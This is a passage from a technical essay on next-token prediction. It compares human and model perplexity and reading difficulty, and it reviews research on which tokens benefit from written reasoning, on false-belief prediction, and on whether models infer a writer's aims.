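By this measure, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, but the estimate has errors in both directions. A small sample makes any predictor's loss look too low. The error was up to half a bit in a test with about 40 samples per prompt, and the players' data had only about ten. This favors the players, but the 1% minimum rating counts against them. If a player gave that rating to every wrong token in a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula would give the right token a probability of only about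 0.2%. The actual effect is smaller because the sampled tokens are mostly plausible. The researchers also tested the models with answers rounded to the same 11 values. Some of the players' high perplexity probably comes from difficulty stating probabilities rather than from poor prediction. In a later comment on the original post, Roger called the first results slightly overstated but was still confident that people lose to even the smallest models in practical use.

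### Did people and models do the same task?

Some readers of the post objected that the comparison was unfair. A language model outputs probabilities directly after training on billions of tokens, while a player has to read the text, consciously work out what might follow and click on an answer, with a few hours' practice at most. The brain may predict words well during reading without those predictions being consciously accessible. One critic compared the experiment to connecting GPT-3 to a robot body, having it play the game on the website without training it to do so, and concluding that GPT-3 can't predict text.

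Another commenter replied that this objection would rule out any comparison between people and AI. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would also struggle if it had to look at the board and move the stones with a robot arm, but it is still better at Go. The reply is right about the researchers' question, which was whether people or models predict better when asked to, but it doesn't establish how well the brain predicts language internally.

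The critic thought that people must predict better than GPT-3 internally, because they were better at writing and mathematics, and these skills develop from prediction. But this assumes the link between prediction and understanding that the experiment was meant to test. A third commenter suggested that people may be much better than GPT-3 at grasping what someone means and much worse at guessing which of several equivalent wordings they will choose. Perplexity depends heavily on wording, so people could score worse overall. Reading times are also weak evidence against the idea that people have a better internal predictor. They don't depend on conscious answers, yet they fit the surprisals of moderately good models better than those of the best ones. Memory limits could also produce this pattern.

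### Why the human average is not a threshold for reasoning

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, of which 99 depend on wording and general knowledge and one depends on an inference. A model's loss averages 3 bits on the 99 tokens and is 5 bits on the inference token. A person's averages 4.5 bits on the 99 and is 0.2 bits on the inference token. Over the whole text, the model averages 3.02 bits and the person 4.46, so the model has a much lower average loss even though it failed to make the inference.

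GPT-3 predicted the next token of ordinary web text correctly almost twice as often as people did, but it may well have been worse than people at predicting the last words of LAMBADA passages, which people can guess only from the whole passage. Its perplexity on these words was 3 without seeing any examples, while OpenAI put people's perplexity at 1 to 2. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that OpenAI gave no source for the human figure. The comparison also favors people because the dataset includes only words that people had managed to guess.

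People also wrote more coherently than GPT-2, even though they predicted text less well. A writer needs only one good continuation, but predicting well requires dividing probability among all the plausible ones. So a model whose loss matches the human average, whether that is 0.7 bits per character or much more, may still reason much worse than people. A model could also reason well before its loss falls to that average, if the remaining loss comes mostly from predicting wording.

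### Garden-path sentences

In other cases, a word takes a reader a lot of effort but adds only a few bits to a model's loss. For example, the garden-path sentence "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation" misleads readers in the same way as Hale's sentence about the horse. The suspect received the file, and adding "who was" before "sent" prevents the misreading.

Surprisal theory correctly predicts that readers slow down at "deserved", but the slowdown it predicts is much too small. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies, including van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) and Huang and colleagues (2024), found predictions that were too small, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Those two studies used self-paced reading, which can't separate the effort of recognizing a word from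 the effort of repairing the sentence.

To separate the two, Timkey and colleagues tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read three kinds of garden-path sentence, matching sentences without the ambiguity, and ordinary sentences from news and novels. They used the ordinary sentences to estimate how reading changes with each bit of surprisal, then used that estimate to predict how much harder the garden-path sentences would be to read. They repeated the calculation for 407 sets of surprisals from six families of language models.

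| Extra difficulty in garden-path sentences | People | Best model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the critical word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers look back from the critical word | 114% | 10% |
| Time before moving past the critical word, if readers look back | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Time before moving past the following word, if readers look back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

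The critical word here is the one that rules out the first interpretation, like "deserved". The last two rows include the time readers spend rereading earlier words. Surprisal roughly accounts for the extra time when readers move on without looking back, although the human figure of 17 milliseconds could be anywhere from 6 to 27. It predicts an effect 11 to 20 times too small when readers do look back.

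No realistic surprisal could close this gap. Even at a generous 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the critical word would need about 34 more bits of surprisal in the garden-path sentence than in its control to reach the low end of the largest effect, which would make it about 17 billion times less likely. The model with that rate never gave any word in the experiment more than 25 bits. Larger models and those trained on more text predicted smaller garden-path effects, just as they fit ordinary reading less well. Models that explicitly represent grammatical structure did no better than the others.

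The extra effort may come from reanalysis, in which readers settle on one structure, discover that it doesn't work and go back to repair it. Alternatively, looking back may only give them time to think, in which case it shouldn't matter much which words they reread. In "The hiker found the dog was an excellent companion", readers have to reinterpret "found". Timkey and colleagues found that ambiguity increased looks at such verbs proportionally more than looks at the noun before them or at the word just before the point where rereading began. This only partly supports reanalysis, because the nearest word still received the most looks overall. Rereading also doesn't guarantee a successful repair, and some researchers think people reread to confirm their first interpretation.

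Limited memory is another possible explanation. In Levy's theory, readers keep track of every possible structure, however unlikely. If the correct structure has a probability of 1 in 64 before the critical word and all the others rule that word out, the word's surprisal is at least 6 bits. At the usual rate for ordinary reading, 6 bits would add only about 12 to 24 milliseconds. Readers who keep only a few likely structures in mind may already have dropped the correct one and would have to reconstruct it. Timkey and colleagues' results fit both explanations, which could also work together if readers get stuck because of limited memory and then reanalyze the sentence.

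### Response times and written reasoning

A difficult sentence slows a reader by less than a second, but reasoning problems can take much longer. Reasoning models are language models trained further, with rewards for correct answers, to write out a chain of thought before answering. The number of tokens in this chain is a rough measure of how much computation the model uses on a problem. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) found in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that this number predicts how long people take to solve the same problems.

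*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between human effort and DeepSeek-R1's effort averages 0.57 among problems of the same type and is 0.97 across seven types. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic required the least effort from both people and models, and puzzles that involve inferring a rule from pairs of colored grids required the most. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it compares only seven types of problem, which differ greatly in difficulty. The 0.57 is better evidence that models and people find the same individual problems hard.

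Longer problems take more time to read, which could by itself create a correlation between people's response times and the length of models' reasoning. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, corrected for this in a test of 120 people on 160 short puzzles. In one, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something seem like part of the act. Participants choose whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. After the correction, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but was told to think step by step. The difference from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not statistically reliable, so the match may not depend entirely on training with rewards for correct answers. People also did much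 worse on the puzzles that R1 got wrong, averaging 48% compared with 83% on the rest.

A correlation doesn't show that the model needs the extra tokens. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied how much OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote before answering, including a condition with no reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to write more about hard problems because their training data pairs such problems with longer demonstrations.

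Hu and Wang argue that the correlation reflects more than a habit of writing at length. In two sizes of the same OpenAI model, harder versions of arithmetic problems led to longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons. They also cite a study in which smaller models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones had a correlation of 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. If copying the length of demonstrations were enough, the smaller models should have matched human response times more closely. Hu and Wang also found that the match hardly changed with the model's effort setting, but this is a weak test because the setting had little effect on how much the models wrote. These results make it likely that reasoning length tracks difficulty, but they don't explain why accuracy hardly changed when Vankov and colleagues removed the reasoning.

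### Loss and effort

Next-token loss measures something different from both rereading and reasoning length. Suppose a web page contains the line "17 × 24 = 408". A person might take ten seconds to work out the product, while a reader who trusts the writer hardly pauses at it. However long the answer took to calculate, a model that can't multiply and gives every three-digit number the same probability has a loss of 9.8 bits on it, almost the same as on three random digits of a telephone number.

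The loss doesn't penalize computation either. A standard transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the next word is "of" or the answer to a difficult problem. To use more computation on a problem, it has to write out intermediate steps, and next-token training teaches it to write them only where the training text contains them.

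## Finding the tokens where reasoning lowers the loss

A model that writes out intermediate steps can use more computation on a prediction. One way to look for inference-dependent tokens is therefore to have a model predict a token, then write some reasoning and predict the same token again. If the true token gets a higher probability the second time, the reasoning has lowered the loss on that token.

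### The reasoning gain

Write $x_t$ for the true next token, $x_{<t}$ for the text before it, and $c$ for the thought, the reasoning that the model writes after reading that text. The reasoning gain, in bits, is

$$g_t=\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same quantity to reward models during training, but the second term comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions instead of the current model.

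In the earlier example of "17 × 24 = 408", a model that guesses the answer has a loss of 9.8 bits. If it first works out that 340 + 68 = 408 and then gives "408" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 bits, so the gain from reasoning is about 9.8 bits.

Like the improvement on Janelle's pronoun, such gains can have almost no effect on the average loss. If reasoning raises the probability of one token in 10,000 from 0.5 to 0.99, it lowers the loss on that token by 0.99 bits but the average loss by only 0.0001 bits per token. If it also made each of the other 9,999 tokens 0.01% less likely, it would add 1.44 bits in total, and the average loss would rise.

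The model must write the thought before it sees the true next token, so the thought contains no information about that token that the context lacks. It therefore can't help a perfect predictor, as Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) note in *Quiet-STaR*. Averaged over the tokens that could come next, the gain is the loss without the thought minus the loss with it. Both losses include the entropy of the next token, which cancels as it does in a comparison of two models, leaving only the excess loss that the thought removed. A positive average gain over many positions therefore shows, without a separate reference model, that some of the loss there was learnable.

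A positive gain on a single token shows much less. Suppose a model reasons about a fair coin toss and raises its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. The gain is 0.85 bits if the coin lands heads and −2.32 bits if it lands tails, an average of −0.74. Counting the tokens with positive gains would still suggest that reasoning helps with half of all tosses.

A gain of zero is also ambiguous. The next token may be random, the thought may be a bad one, or the model may already make the inference in its layers without writing anything. A strong model can probably predict that Anna's coat is wet without a written thought about the umbrella. The reasoning gain therefore detects only inferences that a model can make only by writing them out, and it will miss more inference-dependent tokens as models improve.

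Scoring thoughts one at a time also understates how much they help. If half the thoughts give the true token a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the average surprisal is 1.74 bits. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5, or 1 bit of surprisal.

### Which tokens benefit

Zelikman and colleagues trained the base model Mistral 7B to generate a short thought after every token of a text. Most of the text came from OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages. The model generated several thoughts at each position, and training favored those that most raised the probability of the next few true tokens. A small added network set how much the final prediction relied on the thought.

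On average, the thoughts hardly improved the model's predictions. Most tokens stayed about as predictable as before, but a small fraction of difficult ones became much easier to predict. The paper gives no percentage for this fraction. In an example that Zelikman and colleagues examined, the thoughts seemed to help most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of an applicable theorem, or begin the next step of a proof. In another example, about magnesium and nitrogen, a thought containing the reaction's equation made it easier to predict that magnesium nitride forms when the metal is heated.

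The true fraction may be larger than this experiment could detect. The added network could ignore a thought, which would leave the token's probability unchanged. The thoughts were also very short. In a run on C4, a broader collection of web text, each thought was 16 tokens long, barely enough to multiply two numbers.

Despite the small average gain, the model got much better at answering questions directly. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Training on C4 instead of technical pages raised the scores less, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Zelikman and colleagues had chosen the technical pages because they expected more tokens there to benefit from reasoning. A later method, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), moves the model in stages from written thoughts back to ordinary prediction. If a model learns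 to make the same inferences without writing them out, the measured gain from writing them disappears.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, sorted tokens by difficulty. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. A 14-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to write long chains of thought, read part of a solution to a competition mathematics problem, reasoned about what came next, and earned a reward of 1 if its guess was right and 0 otherwise. The researchers skipped positions where a smaller model was already confident. They then tested the trained model on 200 new problems with their solutions, grouping positions by the original model's entropy, which here means the model's own uncertainty and not the entropy of the text:

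| Model's entropy at the position | Direct prediction | Reasoning, before this training | Reasoning, after this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 ("easy") | 41.6% | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Above 1.0 ("medium") | 29.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Above 1.5 ("hard") | 20.4% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

The table shows how often the model's guess was right. Reasoning after training added between 3.3 and 4.1 percentage points in every group, so the gains weren't concentrated in the hardest one. As a percentage of direct prediction's accuracy, however, the improvement was 8% in the easy group and 16% in the hard group. The groups overlap, since every "hard" position is above the other two thresholds as well. Even the easy group leaves out the tokens the model found very easy.

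In the easy group, reasoning corrected a net 3.5% of predictions. If a fifth of all tokens were above the 0.5 threshold, the net gain would be about 0.7% of all tokens.

These are gains in accuracy, which may not match gains in log probability. A thought that raises the true token's probability from 0.01 to 0.4 saves more than 5 bits, but it doesn't change the accuracy if another token has a probability of 0.5. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of reasoning. Only the reasoning model received the extra training on competition solutions, so some of its advantage could come from learning how such solutions are usually written. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), which uses the same kind of test for its own method, reports that Dong and colleagues' method does not substantially outperform the base model.

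Asking an existing model to think first isn't enough. The middle column shows that before training, reasoning made predictions much worse, though the model was good at solving problems, which is a different task from guessing how a writer will continue. One of the trained model's thoughts lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible continuations of "we can go over some" in a text on vectors. This is reasoning about wording, so even a real gain from reasoning doesn't prove that a token depends on logic or mathematics.

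Hatamizadeh and colleagues picked one random token per document, regardless of difficulty. They had the model write 16 thoughts before that token and rewarded each thought by how much it improved the prediction. If few tokens benefit from reasoning, much of this computation may be wasted, but it shouldn't teach the model bad habits. Training compares the thoughts at a position with one another, so when they all give the true token the same probability, none is favored. With equal computation, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 42.9% on mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 35.7% for Dong and colleagues' method. The two methods also use different rewards, so the result doesn't show that random selection is better than choosing uncertain tokens.

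The type of training text made little difference to the model's average score, which rose from 34.2% to 41.6% with mathematics textbooks, 41.7% with academic papers and 42.1% with web data. This suggests that positions where reasoning helps aren't confined to technical writing, although the web data consisted of question-and-answer pairs, which probably contain more reasoning than ordinary pages.

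The paper also reports that the loss on Wikipedia articles fell from 1.77 to 1.50 nats per token, or by 0.39 bits. If every token that benefited gained one bit, 39% of tokens would have to benefit, which is hard to reconcile with Quiet-STaR's small fraction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the drop to the thoughts, but these figures compare the model before and after training, not the same model with and without a thought, so the drop includes the effects of anything else that the training changed.

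Two papers from 2026 reward predictions of longer stretches of text. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* divides a text into chunks and picks one position in each, favoring those where the model is uncertain. The model then writes a continuation, and the reward depends on how closely its internal states for that continuation match those for the real one. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* first adds thoughts to ordinary training text and trains a model to predict both, then uses reinforcement learning to improve the thoughts. Rewarding whole passages makes sense if an inference helps more in predicting what a writer means than in predicting the exact next word, but it also makes it harder to tell which token benefited.

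The tokens that benefit from reasoning mostly have high surprisal, but they needn't be rare words. Some are rare, such as a theorem's name, but the first word of a proof step is usually common. Sorting the gains from reasoning by both word frequency and surprisal would show how much of the total comes from rare words and how much from common ones that are hard to predict.

### Training on every token or only on answers

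If reasoning matters at only a few tokens, one option is to train on those alone. Lin, Zhang and Xu (2025) tested an extreme version of this in *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training*. They trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on question-answer datasets, either on every token or only on the answer. In one dataset, PrOntoQA, each example lists invented facts and asks whether a statement follows from them, and the answer is "True" or "False".

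Models trained only on answers learned faster at first but stalled at about 80% accuracy on a task where guessing would give 50%. Models trained on every token reached 100%. On simpler questions that hadn't appeared in training, the answer-only models scored about 70% and the all-token models nearly 100%. All-token training also did better on the other reasoning datasets, but results on text classification were mixed.

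This is surprising because much of the loss on the other tokens is noise, since nobody can predict which invented fact comes next. Lin, Zhang and Xu think the noise helps by making it harder for the model to memorize answers. In their experiment on addition problems with some deliberately wrong answers, models trained on every token memorized the errors more slowly.

Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation. A model trained first on everything except the answers, and then only on the answers, also reached 100% on PrOntoQA. The second stage had no noise from other tokens, so the model must have learned something useful in the first, perhaps how the sentences are built and which words refer to the same thing. The answers alone provide little information for learning a language, at most one bit per example, because each is either "True" or "False".

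The advantage disappeared when training started from a pretrained GPT-2 model, and training only on answers was then much faster. This fits the Rho-1 results, where leaving out 40% of tokens helped models that had already learned from a lot of text. Together, the experiments suggest that tokens with little reasoning gain are most valuable early in training, when they teach the model what it needs to reason about other tokens.

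Later in training, predicting every token can make a model worse at reasoning. Dong and colleagues continued ordinary next-token training of their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on the competition solutions, and its score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. The published solutions don't contain long chains of thought, so the model probably stopped writing them.

### High-entropy tokens in reinforcement learning

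The well-known finding in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) that a minority of tokens matters concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a different stage from pretraining. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of successful solutions more likely and those of failed ones less likely. The training tokens come from the model itself, not from a corpus.

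Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning about competition problems and computed the model's entropy at each token. At just over half of the tokens the entropy was below 0.01, meaning the model was almost certain what to write next. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly common words that connect or introduce steps, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The researchers call the uncertain positions forks because the word chosen there can change the direction of the argument.

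They then ran the reinforcement learning with updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all three model sizes, compared with using every token:

| Base model | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. One reason is that a model tends to write the same low-entropy tokens in both its successful and failed attempts, so comparing those attempts doesn't show whether the tokens helped. Wang and colleagues argue that concentrating on high-entropy tokens also keeps the model trying varied approaches. The 32B model's solutions also became 24% longer, which may account for some of its improvement.

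None of this shows that a fifth of the tokens in a training corpus provide most of the benefit of pretraining. Some high-entropy positions in a corpus are places where an argument could change direction, but others come before strangers' names and telephone numbers. If "however" and "so" can both lead to the correct answer, the reward in reinforcement learning doesn't favor either. In pretraining, the next-token loss still penalizes the model for not predicting which one the writer chose, and much of that penalty comes from the entropy of the choice.

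Next-token training seems to create most of the forks. After reinforcement learning, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were also in the top fifth for the base model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can make it perform nearly as well as its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. Changing what the model associates with those tokens in training can remove the effect. The base model could evidently already reason, and its first tokens determined whether it did.

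*ReMiT* (2026) connects the two stages by using a model trained with reinforcement learning as a reference for further training on a corpus. In its examples, that model gives connectives such as "First", "But", "So" and "Let" much higher probabilities than a model trained only on demonstrations does. These are again among the most common words in English. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining loss to make predictions more or less concentrated. More concentrated predictions gave later reinforcement learning a better start, so high entropy isn't valuable for its own sake.

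### Is mathematics easier to predict than web text?

Text that is hard for people to understand can still be easy to predict. A mathematics textbook keeps to a standard style and notation, and its steps follow from one another. A personal blog may wander off its subject, name friends who appear on no other page, and use odd words for no particular reason. A good model could therefore have lower perplexity on difficult mathematics than on casual web text.

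The losses that Hatamizadeh and colleagues report for Qwen3-1.7B, before they trained it further, give some support to this. Its loss was 1.06 nats per token (a perplexity of about 2.9) on Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of mathematical and general reasoning problems, and 1.77 (about 5.8) on the Wikipedia articles.

But this is only a partial test. The reasoning collection isn't limited to hard mathematics, and Wikipedia articles are edited reference texts, not idle chatter. A model's loss also depends on how much similar text it has seen, so heavy training on mathematics would make mathematics look inherently predictable. Loss per token also depends on token length, and numbers and formulas often break into short tokens. If the Wikipedia tokens were 1.67 times as long on average, the two losses per character would be equal. A better test would compare one model's bits per byte on new competition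 solutions and new personal blogs.

Mathematics can also be hard to learn even if a trained model has low perplexity on it. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* found that tokens in reasoning texts and code were among the last that models learned. The two kinds of text might therefore rank in the opposite order for a small or briefly trained model.

Written mathematics may be predictable partly because it includes intermediate steps. In "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408", the writer has already done the multiplication, so a model that can only add can predict the last number. Because the steps replace reasoning the model would otherwise have to do, reasoning lowers the loss on "408" much less here than on a page that gives only the answer.

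## Finding the tokens that depend on beliefs and intentions

Some words are hard to predict without knowing what a person believes or wants. Where a character looks for his keys depends on where he thinks they are, and whether a reviewer writes "luckily" or "unfortunately" depends on what she thinks of the product. On the concentrated view, modelling minds lowers the loss only at a few decisive words, such as the word for the place where a deceived character will look. On the diffuse view, knowing what a writer wants makes many common words slightly more predictable. Both views could be right, but they have to be tested differently.

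Suppose that in a 500-word article, modelling a character's belief saves 3 bits on one word, while knowing the writer's aim saves 0.02 bits on every word, or 10 bits in total. Saving 0.02 bits raises a word's probability by only 1.4%, for instance from 0.300 to 0.304, which is too little to notice on any single word. A search for words with large gains would therefore find the one word with the 3-bit gain but miss the larger total gain from knowing the writer's aim.

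### Predicting where a character will look

In the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a child hears a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. The child then has to say where the owner will look for it. Trott, Jones and colleagues turned this into a test of next-word prediction in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022). In one of their 12 stories, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna moves the book to a basket. In a matching version, Sean watches her move it. The last sentence is either "Sean goes to get the book from the" or "Sean thinks the book is in the". The stories also vary the order in which they mention the two places, which brings the total to 192 passages.

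The effect of Sean's knowledge on a model's prediction is

$$B=\log_2\frac{p(\text{box}\mid\text{away})}{p(\text{basket}\mid\text{away})}-\log_2\frac{p(\text{box}\mid\text{watching})}{p(\text{basket}\mid\text{watching})}$$

Each term is the surprisal of "basket" minus the surprisal of "box". Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2 when Sean was away, and "box" 0.1 and "basket" 0.7 when he was watching. The surprisal of "box" is 0.7 bits in the first case and 3.3 in the second, and $B$ is 4.4 bits. If the model is biased toward the word "box" in both cases, the bias raises both terms equally and cancels.

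Trott and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. It gave the correct place the higher probability in 74.5% of passages. People who completed the same sentences were right 82.7% of the time, and their answers depended on the character's knowledge even after the researchers accounted for GPT-3's probabilities. But the 82.7% excludes 513 of the 1,156 people recruited online, because they wrongly answered questions about where the object really was. When the researchers included them and left out only answers that named neither place, human accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

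This is good evidence that attentive readers use a character's knowledge to predict what comes next. The study recorded completions, not reading times, so it doesn't show whether readers slow down at a word that conflicts with that knowledge. It also provides no evidence about goals, because the passages vary what a character knows but not what anyone wants.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran a replication with 41 open models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* and found that only 14 responded reliably to the character's knowledge. The best again scored 74.5%, while the average was 56.4%, not far above chance. Each tenfold increase in size added about 8 percentage points. In an analysis of all the models together, $B$ averaged 1.5, or about 2.2 bits if the logarithms were natural. If that effect is centred on even odds, the correct place gets 68% of the two places' shared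 probability, which saves 0.44 bits compared with an even guess. These models therefore saved much less on the decisive word than the 3 bits in the invented example, although a stronger model could save more.

### The effect of "thinks"

The wording of the last sentence can matter as much as the story. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 models. Their most detailed results are for OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training text they searched to make sure that it didn't contain the passages. The table shows how often the base models chose the correct place:

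| Model size | Away, "goes to get" | Away, "thinks" | Watching, "goes to get" | Watching, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the object's original place in 94% of the stories where the character was away and 81% of those where he was watching. With "goes to get", the figures were 54% and 10%. The character's knowledge affected both predictions, but "thinks" made the model more likely to choose the original place whether he was away or watching.

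Kouwenhoven and colleagues also took the difference between the model's internal states for "thinks" and "goes to get" and added it to the states for passages that said "goes to get". The model then behaved more as it did with "thinks", doing better when the character was away and worse when he was watching. Instruction tuning reduced the effect of wording, while training for reasoning increased it.

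This bias may come from English usage, since people tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it may be false and "knows" it when it is true. In Trott and colleagues' replication, human readers showed the same bias, about as strongly as the typical model. A writer who has just described Sean watching the move has little reason to add what he thinks, so "thinks" may signal a false belief in ordinary text. If so, a model lowers its loss by learning that signal, even though this makes it do worse on a test where half the beliefs after "thinks" are true.

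Other errors are harder to excuse. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested whether models could predict where the person who moved an object would look for it. She always knows where it is, but when the sentence said that she "thinks" it is somewhere, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 favored the original place. The other character's belief also influenced the model's prediction about her. During training, the model learned to report where objects were before it learned to predict what characters believed. Even at the end of training, it couldn't reliably name the character who had first put the object down, although the story depends on who did what.

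The same study suggests that success requires both a large model and a lot of training text. Pythia models of every size, trained on roughly a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, performed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model.

Small changes to a story can also make models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Ullman (2023) took a well-known story in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often failed to recognize that the character would now know what was inside. Sclar and colleagues (2025) searched for stories that would be difficult for models, and GPT-4o got only 9% of them right. Both models are old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the performance of leading models as brittle, even though they match people on many standard tests.

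### Beliefs, photographs and code

A model could predict where Sean will look without a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. It needs a record of where the book was when he last saw it, separate from where the book is now. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of two seven-billion-parameter models. The probes could separately identify a character's belief and the true state of the world.

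Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, asked whether models use the same mechanism for beliefs and for other kinds of records. A photograph still shows the old scene after someone moves the furniture. In Python code, a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, whereas a second name for the same list shows the new ones. The researchers wrote matching problems about beliefs, photographs and lists. They then tested individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, by transferring each head's output from one problem to another to see whether the answer changed.

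In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same heads detected an outdated record in all three kinds of problem. Effects across the model's 1,920 heads correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code. The signal from one task could also replace its counterpart in another. A signal extracted from photograph stories shifted the model's preference between the two answers in belief stories by 23.2 logits, compared with 20.9 for the signal from belief stories themselves and 15.6 for the one from code. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also performs computations specific to beliefs, and note that one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs.

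This complicates the concentrated view. None of these studies counted how often the next word in ordinary text depends on a false belief. If such words are rare, predicting them well hardly changes the average loss, as with Janelle's pronoun. But code and text about photographs, old maps and out-of-date timetables may also train the mechanism that predicts them, so false-belief words' share of the loss is a poor guide to whether a model will learn to predict them.

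### Inferring the writer from the text

The diffuse view depends on the people who write texts rather than the characters in them, and Andreas (2022) gives its theoretical basis in *Language Models as Agent Models*. In his account, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate, and produces text that carries it out. A language model gets only the text. But writers differ, and each document usually comes from one of them, so a model that infers from the opening what kind of person is writing can better predict the rest. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence the models' predictions.

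He illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article listed ten statements its author believed, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he started the network in the average state for the first type of author, it generated articles consistent with that type 89% of the time.

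His clearest example from real text is a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favorable. That unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. But liking a product is a simple attitude, much easier to detect than a plan to persuade or deceive.

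Researchers have also looked for chatbots' representations of their users. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that probes could identify a user's demographic group with 100% accuracy by the middle layers of every model tested, though in some of the conversations the users had stated their group outright.

Probe accuracy is also hard to interpret when the text reveals the attribute being probed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined published probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status, which had accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. A classifier with no access to the model scored between 0.92 and 0.98 using only short sequences from the text of the conversations. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores can't show whether the model represents them.

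A model can lower its loss by representing "this writer is a teenager" or by representing only a style of writing that teenagers share, because either one makes the next words more predictable. So even if knowing about the writer improves predictions across many tokens, that wouldn't prove that the model represents a mind, let alone that the model has goals of its own.

### Adding the writer's aim to the context

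To test the diffuse view on the loss itself, we can put a true statement of the writer's aim, $z$, before the text and add up the changes in log probability over all $T$ tokens:

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log_2 p(x_t\mid z,x_{<t})-\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]=\log_2\frac{p(x\mid z)}{p(x)}$$

The second equality holds because the probability of the whole text, $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on what comes before it. Each term resembles a reasoning gain, except that a statement of the aim may add information that the context lacks, which a thought cannot do. Such a statement can therefore help even a perfect predictor.

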